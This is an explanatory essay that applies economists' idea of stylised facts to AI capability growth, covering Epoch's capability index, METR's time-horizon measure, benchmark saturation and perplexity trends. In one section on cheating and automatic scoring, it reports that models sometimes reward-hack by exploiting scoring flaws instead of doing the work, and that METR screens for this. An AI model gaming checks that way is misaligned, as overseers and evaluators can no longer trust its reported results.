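# Stylised facts about the growth of AI capability and deployment

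## What a stylised fact is and how one is established

A stylised fact is a broad regularity in data, stated without its exceptions, that any theory of the subject should explain. The term comes from economics. For example, people with more education tend to earn more over their lives, although some people with doctorates earn less than people who left university sooner. Similar regularities exist in how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems perform, how much computation and money goes into them, and how widely people and firms use them.

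Much of the interest in these regularities comes from the debate over takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Theories disagree about how abrupt takeoff would be, and for now the main evidence for testing them is the growth of AI so far.

### Models, benchmarks and growth rates

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The developer, the company or laboratory that builds the model, sets those numbers by training, which means running the program on large amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. Inference is the use of the trained model, for example to answer a question or write code, and each use takes further computation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to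 compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time of its release. Deployment is the use of AI systems by people and firms, which analysts measure by users, revenue, adoption or work done.

Many of these quantities grow by multiplication, so researchers usually plot them on a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on this scale stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year appears as a straight line, and a change in its growth rate appears as a bend.

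The slope of that line is the continuous growth rate, g, in the formula x(t) = x(0) × e^(gt). The doubling time T is the value of t at which e^(gt) equals 2, so

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

A quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of g = ln 3, or about 1.10 a year, and doubles every 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. According to a Federal Reserve table, US output per hour grew by an average of 3.0 per cent a year between 1952 and 1973, a rate at which it doubles in a little over 23 years. Halving the doubling time means doubling the growth rate. The formula applies only to steady exponential growth, so a benchmark score that rises by ten percentage points every year has no constant doubling time.

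### Kaldor's six facts

The economist Nicholas Kaldor introduced the term in a paper for a 1958 conference in Corfu, published in 1961, as the reference entry *Stylized Facts* records. He wanted a starting point for theories of how capitalist economies grow. Smith (2019), in *The Great Ratios in economics*, reprints his list, which comes to this in shortened form ("capital" meaning the machines, buildings and other equipment used in production):

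1. Total output and output per worker grow at a steady trend rate, and productivity growth has no recorded tendency to fall.
2. Capital per worker keeps rising, whichever statistical measure of capital one picks.
3. The rate of profit on capital is steady, at least in developed capitalist societies, and well above the yield on safe government bonds.
4. The ratio of capital to output has no clear long-term trend, once one allows for how fully firms use their capacity.
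5. The share of profits in income moves with the share of investment in output, and where the investment share is steady, so are the shares of profits and wages.
6. Growth rates differ appreciably between societies, with a range of 2 to 5 per cent among the fast-growing ones.

These six observations are not all independent, because the share of profits in income equals the rate of profit multiplied by the ratio of capital to output. For example, if capital earns 10 per cent a year and is worth three years of output, profits take 30 per cent of income. If the rate of profit and the capital-output ratio both hold steady, the profit share must be steady too. Any list of trends whose quantities are linked by arithmetic likewise contains fewer independent observations than it has entries.

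The steady rate of profit was the main puzzle for growth theory. Economists from Adam Smith and Ricardo to Marx and Wicksell had expected it to fall as capital accumulated. Neoclassical theory, the dominant school in Kaldor's time, also implied a fall, because it derives the return on capital from what one more machine adds to output, and each extra machine per worker should add less. Kaldor wrote that neoclassical theory could not plausibly explain any of the six facts, and he offered his own model.

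Kaldor's opponents answered by assuming that technical progress works like an increase in the number of workers and proceeds at a constant rate. Capital can then grow without becoming more plentiful relative to this "effective" workforce, so the return on capital need not fall. Jones and Romer (2010), in *The New Kaldor Facts*, count the resulting neoclassical growth model as one of the great successes of the field because it accounts for all of the first five facts. Smith remarks on the irony that the rival theory could explain Kaldor's facts. Kaldor's list ruled out any theory in which accumulation by itself must drive profits down, but it was not enough to decide between his own model and the revised neoclassical one.

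Kaldor himself hedged on whether the six statements were true. He argued that recorded statistics always come with snags and qualifications, so a theorist should be free to concentrate on broad tendencies and proceed "as if" they held, without vouching for their historical accuracy. Robert Solow, who had developed the neoclassical growth model, answered in 1970 that the facts were certainly stylised but that "it is possible to question whether they are facts". Yet Kydland and Prescott (1990) point out in *Business Cycles* that Solow credited growth facts much like Kaldor's with a large part in the development of his own model.

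The evidence behind the list was thin. Arroyo Abad and Khalifa, in *What are stylized facts?*, note that Kaldor's paper mentions only two countries, the United States and the United Kingdom, and contains no statistical analysis of long-run behaviour. They define a stylised fact as a statement that purports to describe a real phenomenon and that theory ought to explain, but that, as its users know, nobody can yet validly infer from reliable data. On their account, later data either turn it into an ordinary, well-supported fact or discredit it.

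Early tests of Kaldor's claims and related ones gave mixed results. Lawrence Klein and Richard Kosobud fitted straight-line trends to the logarithms of several supposedly constant ratios, using US data for 1900 to 1953, and found significant trends in all of them except the share of wages and the participation rate. Smith doubts that this settles much, because the usual standard errors are unreliable when each year's value depends heavily on the last, and because the sample includes two world wars. He also plots the share of wages in UK income from 1760 to 2016 and comments that whether it is stable is a matter of judgement.

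Arroyo Abad and Khalifa report that later research, with half a century more data, supported all the facts on the list except the steady return on capital, though most of them only for developed economies. The return on capital held steady in the United Kingdom but declined in most other countries as their economies developed.

Jones and Romer drew up a new list in 2010:

- Flows of goods, ideas, finance and people have enlarged the market for workers and consumers.
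- Growth in population and in income per head has accelerated over thousands of years, from almost nothing to modern rates.
- Growth rates vary more among countries that are further from the technological frontier.
- Differences in measured inputs explain less than half of the gaps in income per head between countries.
- Education and skill per worker are rising throughout the world.
- The growing supply of skilled workers has not led to a sustained fall in their wages relative to those of unskilled workers.

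Jones and Romer regard Kaldor's first five facts as settled and no longer interesting to argue about. Their list differs from his because growth economists had moved on to questions about ideas, institutions, population and skills, not because new data had overturned the old facts. They also acknowledge that Kaldor chose his facts with a model in mind, and that they did the same.

### Whether to measure before theorising

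Theorists who choose facts with a model in mind may pick the ones that fit it. The obvious remedy is to measure first and theorise later, an approach economists argued over in the 1940s.

Wesley Mitchell, the founding research director of the National Bureau of Economic Research in New York, had long thought that booms and slumps should be described before they were explained. Mitchell (1927), in *Results and Plans*, complained that early writers on commercial crises went straight to explanations, arguing about the validity of rival doctrines and paying little attention to what the fluctuations looked like. He and Arthur Burns set out a method that left explanation until after measurement in *Measuring Business Cycles*, whose opening chapter is *Working Plans* (Burns and Mitchell, 1946). They defined a business cycle as an expansion in many economic activities at about the same time, followed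 by a similarly general contraction and revival, the whole lasting from more than one year to ten or twelve. They then dated the peaks and troughs of each series, mostly from monthly figures, divided every cycle into nine stages, expressed the series' level at each stage as a percentage of its average for that cycle, and averaged the results over cycles.

The mathematical economist Tjalling Koopmans reviewed the book a year later in *Measurement Without Theory* (Koopmans, 1947). He compared Burns and Mitchell to Johannes Kepler, who found simple regularities in the motion of the planets before Isaac Newton explained them. He meant this partly as praise, but he thought economists should not wait for a later theorist to explain the regularities they found, and he gave three reasons.

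Koopmans first objected to how Burns and Mitchell chose what to measure. They had looked for long-run changes in the business cycle using seven American series, including pig iron production, orders for railway freight cars and the price of railway shares, and had defended the selection in a few lines. Koopmans argued that the series should be chosen for their relevance, which an economist can judge only with some idea of how fluctuations arise and whom they hurt. Large swings in a short-term interest rate, for example, may hardly matter if employment stays steady.

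Koopmans next argued that a regularity nobody has traced to its causes is "an instrument of unknown reliability" for prediction. An observed regularity usually results from several underlying relations at once, such as how consumers spend, how firms invest, and what the law and technology allow. Any of these can change, and someone who does not know the causes cannot tell which changes would break the regularity. His last argument was that without assumptions about how chance enters the data, an economist throws information away and cannot properly test whether a pattern has changed. He noticed that some of Burns and Mitchell's comparisons shifted appreciably when they left out a single cycle, that of 1927 to 1933.

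Rutledge Vining replied on behalf of the National Bureau in 1949. He argued that the book was meant to find hypotheses rather than test them, and that forcing all empirical work into one method would do harm, according to Fucidji and Neris in *Another look at Wesley C. Mitchell’s Economic Methodology*. They add that the charge of measurement without theory was unfair with regard to the choice of variables, because Mitchell had first surveyed nine theories of the business cycle.

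Starting with the explanation, as Koopmans preferred, is also risky when data are scarce, because many theories fit and a theorist can usually adjust one to match whatever is already known. Arroyo Abad and Khalifa warn that even the best explanation may then be little more than a "just-so story" that fits the evidence by luck or because it was tailored to fit. Their remedy, drawn from Kaldor's practice, is to agree on additional facts that supporters of rival theories all find plausible, and to require every theory to account for them.

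Supposed facts can mislead theorists as well. Through the 1970s and 1980s economists commonly believed that prices run above trend in booms and below it in slumps, and Kydland and Prescott report that this belief strongly influenced research on business cycles. Prominent economists criticised one model because it failed to predict the pattern. Kydland and Prescott then found, without needing a finished theory of inflation, that US prices from 1954 to 1989 tended to be high relative to trend when output was low.

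Kydland and Prescott seem right that theory must guide the choice of facts, but that reporting facts without a full probability model can still be scientific. The case for reporting is, if anything, stronger for AI. Koopmans could say that economists already had better theories of economic behaviour than Kepler had of motion. AI researchers have no theory as settled of why a given amount of training produces a given ability, so it would be unreasonable for them to wait for one before recording what happens. But Koopmans's warning about reliability applies fully to AI. If a steady rise in ability depends on a steady rise in spending, it may end when spending stops rising.

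### Four tests of a regularity

The history of the growth facts suggests that a solid regularity, unlike a fragile one, holds when the measure, period or developer changes, and continues to hold in data collected after someone first stated it.

Kaldor's second fact was meant to hold whichever statistical measure of capital was used. In AI the measure is often a score on one benchmark, and a trend in that score may depend as much on the tasks as on the models. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so its growth must slow near the top even if ability keeps rising. Koopmans pointed out that averages taken at peaks are biased upwards, because the analyst picked those months for being high. A series of the best scores at each date has a similar bias whenever luck affects the scores. A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one because, as Smith notes, any test of a claim also tests the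 choices made in measuring it, so the measure may be at fault.

The growth pattern found in the data can depend on the length and dates of the sample. Kaldor described steady growth, while Jones and Romer described accelerating growth. These findings are compatible because Kaldor's covers modern industrial economies over decades and Jones and Romer's covers humanity over millennia. Many AI series cover only a few years, so moving the starting point by a year can change the estimated growth rate substantially. The problem is worse when the series is non-stationary, meaning that its average, spread or growth rate changes over time.

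Comparing developers helps test whether a trend in AI is general, just as comparing countries does for a trend in economic growth. The steady return on capital looked like a general law until economists examined more countries and found that it described Britain. A trend in AI might likewise reflect one company's rapid catch-up or the timing of its model releases. Even when several developers show the same trend, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because they buy similar chips, read the same research and hire from one another.

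New data provide the most demanding test, because nobody can choose the measure or the starting date to suit results that do not exist yet. The belief about prices and booms failed when Kydland and Prescott checked it against the postwar record. AI trends can be tested this way quickly, since a quantity that doubles every eight months should double three times in the two years after someone publishes the trend. However, once a benchmark is well known, developers can train their models for it, a problem with no counterpart in Kaldor's subject. Later scores on the same tasks are therefore not entirely fresh evidence, and the evidence for a trend is stronger if the trend also holds on tasks written after the claim.

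## Putting AI capability on a single scale

A trend line needs scores spanning many years, which no single benchmark provides. When a benchmark is new and hard, most models score near zero or near the level expected from guessing, such as 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options. Scores then climb steeply as models improve, and flatten out as the best ones approach 100 per cent, a stage researchers call saturation. Plotted over time, the scores form a stretched S.

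Benchmark scores don't separate strong models from weaker ones at either end of the S-curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI's early models GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would probably both score close to perfect on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, and some within months. A researcher who wants a longer series must either join several benchmarks together or measure difficulty in a unit with no upper limit.

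### Joining benchmarks: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and his colleagues, from the research organisation Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, joined benchmarks together. Their method is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date and reports in different units. It gives every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the model's score with a logistic curve:

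score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope, α, depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and scores rise steeply over a narrow range of capability, whereas questions that range from trivial to very hard give a small α and a slow rise.

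It helps to turn the formula round. The log-odds of a score s, ln(s / (1 − s)), equal α × (C − D), so on this transformed scale the S-curve becomes a straight line. Suppose researchers test an older and a newer model on an easy benchmark A and a harder benchmark B:

| | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | 12% |
| Newer model | 95% | 88% |

If A is the reference, with difficulty 0 and slope 1, each model's capability is the log-odds of its score on A, which is about 1 for the older model and 3 for the newer one. On B, the log-odds rise by 4, from about −2 to 2, while capability rises by 2, so B has a slope of 2. The log-odds on B are zero at a capability of 2, halfway between the two models, so B has a difficulty of 2.

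B can now be used to place models that nobody tested on A. A third, still newer model scores 98 per cent on B. Its log-odds are about 4, which puts it two units above B's difficulty, at a capability of 4. A much earlier model, whose only score is 27 per cent on A, has a capability of −1. These two models are five units apart on the scale. They can be compared without having taken the same test because the two models in the table took both tests.

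The real calculation used 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to link the others. No set of values fits every score exactly, so they used a computer to search for the values that minimise the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values.

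The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, as in the example with benchmark A. On this scale, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 2.65.

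The formula also shows that a score near the top of a benchmark gives an imprecise estimate of capability. On a benchmark of 200 questions with a slope of 1, a model that scores 50 per cent has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.14 capability units. At 98 per cent the standard error is about 0.5 units, nearly as much as Ho and colleagues estimate the best models gain in a year. Scores near zero on very hard benchmarks are imprecise for the same reason. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since almost all the scores so far lie on the flat, low part of the curve.

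The scale also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that theirs lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight. The formula represents ability as a single number, a simplification that works fairly well.

### Timing people: METR's time horizon

The index rates a benchmark as difficult if AI models do badly on it. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's X% time horizon as the length of task that it completes about X per cent of the time. This measure works only if the time a task takes a person predicts whether AI models succeed at it, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that it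 is a strong predictor. METR attributes this to AI agents, which are models that act through a series of steps with software tools, having more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step.

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged the suite to 228. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

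METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one hour and four hours average to two. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

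The AI agent attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the curve that it fits to these results:

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)).

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. It chooses the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks. The probability of success falls from near one on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones, and β sets how steeply it falls.

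When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 50 per cent, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting the probability to 80 per cent and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes on METR's original suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two horizons determine the whole curve and imply a β of about 0.58. That is very shallow, so the curve predicts success on about a third of 16-hour tasks. The 80% horizon was no better than that of some older models, so a model can set a record at one success rate without setting one at another.

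The horizon measures task length by how long people take, though people often misread it as the time an AI agent can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent's average success rate is 50%, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

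METR's formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty. The slope varies by model in METR's formula and by benchmark in the ECI. When METR gave all models the same slope, the formula predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than any alternative METR tested.

### Why "constant progress" depends on the scale

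METR's formula uses the logarithm of task length, so a linear rise in the index can correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion between the two scales, the 50% horizon doubles with every gain of about 0.19 index units. The table shows this conversion for a hypothetical series of models whose horizon doubles every year. The last column shows their success rate on a four-hour task, assuming a slope β of 1.

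| Year | 50% horizon | Index | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2.35 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 2.54 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2.73 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 2.91 | 67% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 3.10 | 80% |
| 5 | 32 hours | 3.29 | 89% |

The index rises at a constant rate. The horizon in hours accelerates, since each year's gain is twice the one before. The success rate on four-hour tasks rises at an increasing rate at first, then at a decreasing rate. All three columns describe the same models, so a claim that AI progress is "accelerating" is meaningful only if it specifies the scale. Two scales are sure to agree about acceleration only if one is a linear function of the other, as is roughly true of the index and the logarithm of the horizon.

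Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of these scales is the right one. To say how much better one model is than another, he writes, we need an interval scale, where each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Benchmarks and horizons measure things related to capability, but a one-unit gain may reflect more improvement at some points on the scale than at others. Lewis seems right that nobody can say in general whether the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was bigger than the step before it. But a straight line on an arbitrary scale is still useful for forecasting, because anyone can extend it and check whether the next model falls on it.

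*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. It finds that difficulty does rise this way over most of the range, but hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If ability grew steadily, the horizon would rise quickly while models crossed the flat stretch and then more slowly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives figures that place this crossing roughly between GPT-4, with a horizon of 4 minutes, and o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, with a horizon of 40 minutes.

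A third scale shows much less progress over the same years. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, barely differ on it. METR's scale puts the same two models at about 4 minutes and about 6 hours. The two scales probably differ because log-perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, while most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz adds that log-perplexity scores also depend on how a developer splits text into pieces and on its choice of data, which makes it hard to compare companies.

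### Errors at the top of the task suite

METR can bracket a model's ability only if the suite contains tasks that the model fails. In the 228-task suite, 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

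With so few failures on long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on results for shorter ones. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This is strictly better performance, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and without them it falls more steeply and crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

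A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. METR has published about 15 per cent of its suite, and when it left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine learning research tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the result only shows how much a few tasks can matter.

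Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the focus on the 50% horizon because a model that fails half the time is not reliable. He adds that the suite can still measure plenty of further progress at 80% or 95% success. Its tasks are long enough for this, since Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour. But METR found that the 80% horizon depends even more on the choice of curve than the 50% horizon does, and reasonable alternatives can as much as double it for recent models. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

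The human times are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of its own estimates fall within a factor of four. Because overestimating a task's length makes it look longer, the tasks that look longest are likely to be ones METR has overestimated. A rough correction for this noise lowers Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR warns against relying on the figure.

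METR's horizons are also biased downwards, because METR averages only successful human attempts and leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking the failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. However, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and true growth would be faster than measured.

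*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later update from METR, adds tasks to the suite that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Timing people on such tasks is expensive, however, so a longer suite is likely to rely more on estimates of how long they take.

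### Cheating and automatic scoring

Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. On the hardest tasks in the suite, that decision can affect a model's result more than its legitimate work does.

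Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, passes five honestly, cheats on two and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 50 per cent and its horizon is 16 hours. Leaving out the two tasks raises the rate to 62.5 per cent, and counting them as passes raises it to 70 per cent. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, those rates correspond to horizons of about 38 and 68 hours. In a full fit, results on other tasks would dampen the effect, but only a little if the suite has few long tasks.

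Automatic scoring also affects which tasks get into the suite, because METR chooses tasks with clear success criteria that a program can check. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, quotes METR's own list of how these tasks differ from real ones. According to the list, automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements, none of the tasks involves dealing with other agents, few require economical use of a scarce resource, and very few penalise mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls this a selection bias that favours clear-cut work over the messier work of real jobs. METR largely agrees. It found similar exponential trends in other domains but with different horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

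The November 2026 update includes some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

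## Trends in measured capability

The time horizon of the best AI models, meaning the length of software task they complete half the time, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the estimated rate depends on where the series starts. The first three rows of the table give doubling times that METR published in January 2026. The fourth comes from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which uses longer tasks. The last column projects each rate forward to the end of 2026 from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours in late November 2025.

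| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 42 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 114 hours |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold | 64 hours |

Starting the series in 2024 instead of 2023 nearly triples the projection. Both periods are short, and a few models determine the slope in each.

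Comparing individual models shows where the pace changed. The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, doubling about every 6.3 months. Lee gives a horizon of 3 hours for GPT-5 (METR's original suite gave 2 hours 17 minutes) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months from o1 to GPT-5 and every 3 months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. The last figure is very uncertain because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be eight months if the true horizon were at the bottom of that interval and six weeks if it were at the top.

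The speed-up after o1 is more striking because models had already passed the easy stretch Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. If ability had kept improving steadily, doublings should have slowed.

Errors in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks may account for part of this. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too high, so is the measured growth rate. Another weakness is that the seven-month figure rests partly on older measurements, including those of early models. In January METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets models use tools.

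METR's November update adds longer and more open-ended tasks and covers publicly released models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two January figures for recent data, 4.3 and 2.9 months. METR added the new tasks after publishing the trend, so the update tests the trend better than running another model on the old suite would have. The tasks are still weighted towards work that a program can check.

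The Epoch Capabilities Index suggests a similar pace. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, the best models gain a little over half a unit a year. If the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units, it would double every four to five months. This is only weak confirmation, because Ho and colleagues derived the conversion between units and doublings from models that METR had measured.

### How long benchmarks last

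Ordinary benchmarks have a ceiling, so they show rapid progress mainly by becoming useless. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, list the gains made during most of 2025:

| Benchmark | Best score around the start of 2025 | Best score later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from over 100 fields) | 5% | 25% |
| FrontierMath (problems that take experts hours or days) | 10% | 25% |
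| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science, multiple choice) | 75% | 85% |

They add that developers achieved these gains largely without larger training runs.

When Epoch AI released the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

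Older benchmarks lasted longer than recent ones. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki writes that models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period by around GPT-4, which came out about four years after GPT-2 and three after GPT-3. METR published its task suite in March 2025 and enlarged it in January 2026. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

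It is tempting to read these shortening lives as a measure of acceleration, but they also depend on how people write benchmarks. In the formula behind Epoch's index, each unit of capability adds α, the benchmark's slope, to the log-odds of a score. A rise from 10 to 90 per cent raises the log-odds by 2 × ln 9, or about 4.4. If the best models gain v units of capability a year, the rise takes

4.4 / (α × v) years.

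With v at 0.55, scores take eight years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and two years on one with a slope of 4. A benchmark whose problems are all equally difficult has a steep slope, so models can go from solving almost none of them to almost all of them in a short time, even if they improve no faster than before.

### Pretraining perplexity

Log-perplexity offers a way round the ceiling. Before a model sees each token, a word or piece of a word, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

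log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A model that always splits its probability equally among ten tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 10. A model that predicts every token correctly and with certainty has a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Researchers compute perplexity on held-out text, which the model did not see in training.

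In November 2026, OpenAI published internal figures measured on its own computer code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47.

Most of the fall came after the long standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research. He also reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics once the company moved to the model at 0.76. Nobody could have predicted that from the curve, and he does not claim to know what models will be able to do at 0.70.

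Perplexity avoids the usual kind of saturation because there is no list of questions to finish. Even a very good model is unsure about many tokens, and each small improvement in its probabilities changes the score. However, some of any text is unpredictable, which sets a floor at an unknown level. An improvement in log-perplexity from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach the floor, while each further small gain brings a larger increase in ability. A flattening curve would therefore be hard to interpret.

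The scale is also less reliable for early models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on different data, so Pachocki considers their performance on code a poor guide to their general ability. Later models may not be strictly comparable either. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so an uncorrected switch to them could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, especially as OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

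In the one outside comparison, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and got 0.819, close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. A second company has therefore reached a similar level, but one model can't show whether Microsoft's progress followed the same path as OpenAI's.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

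Most technologies eventually follow an S-curve, which looks exponential in its early part. A logistic curve is 10 per cent below its initial exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and 50 per cent below when it reaches half. The halfway point is the inflection point, after which each year's absolute gain gets smaller. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than a factor of twelve, so that measurement could not detect a shortfall of 50 per cent.

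In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data supported an S-curve as well as an exponential. METR had considered S-curves, but its fit put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). They found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

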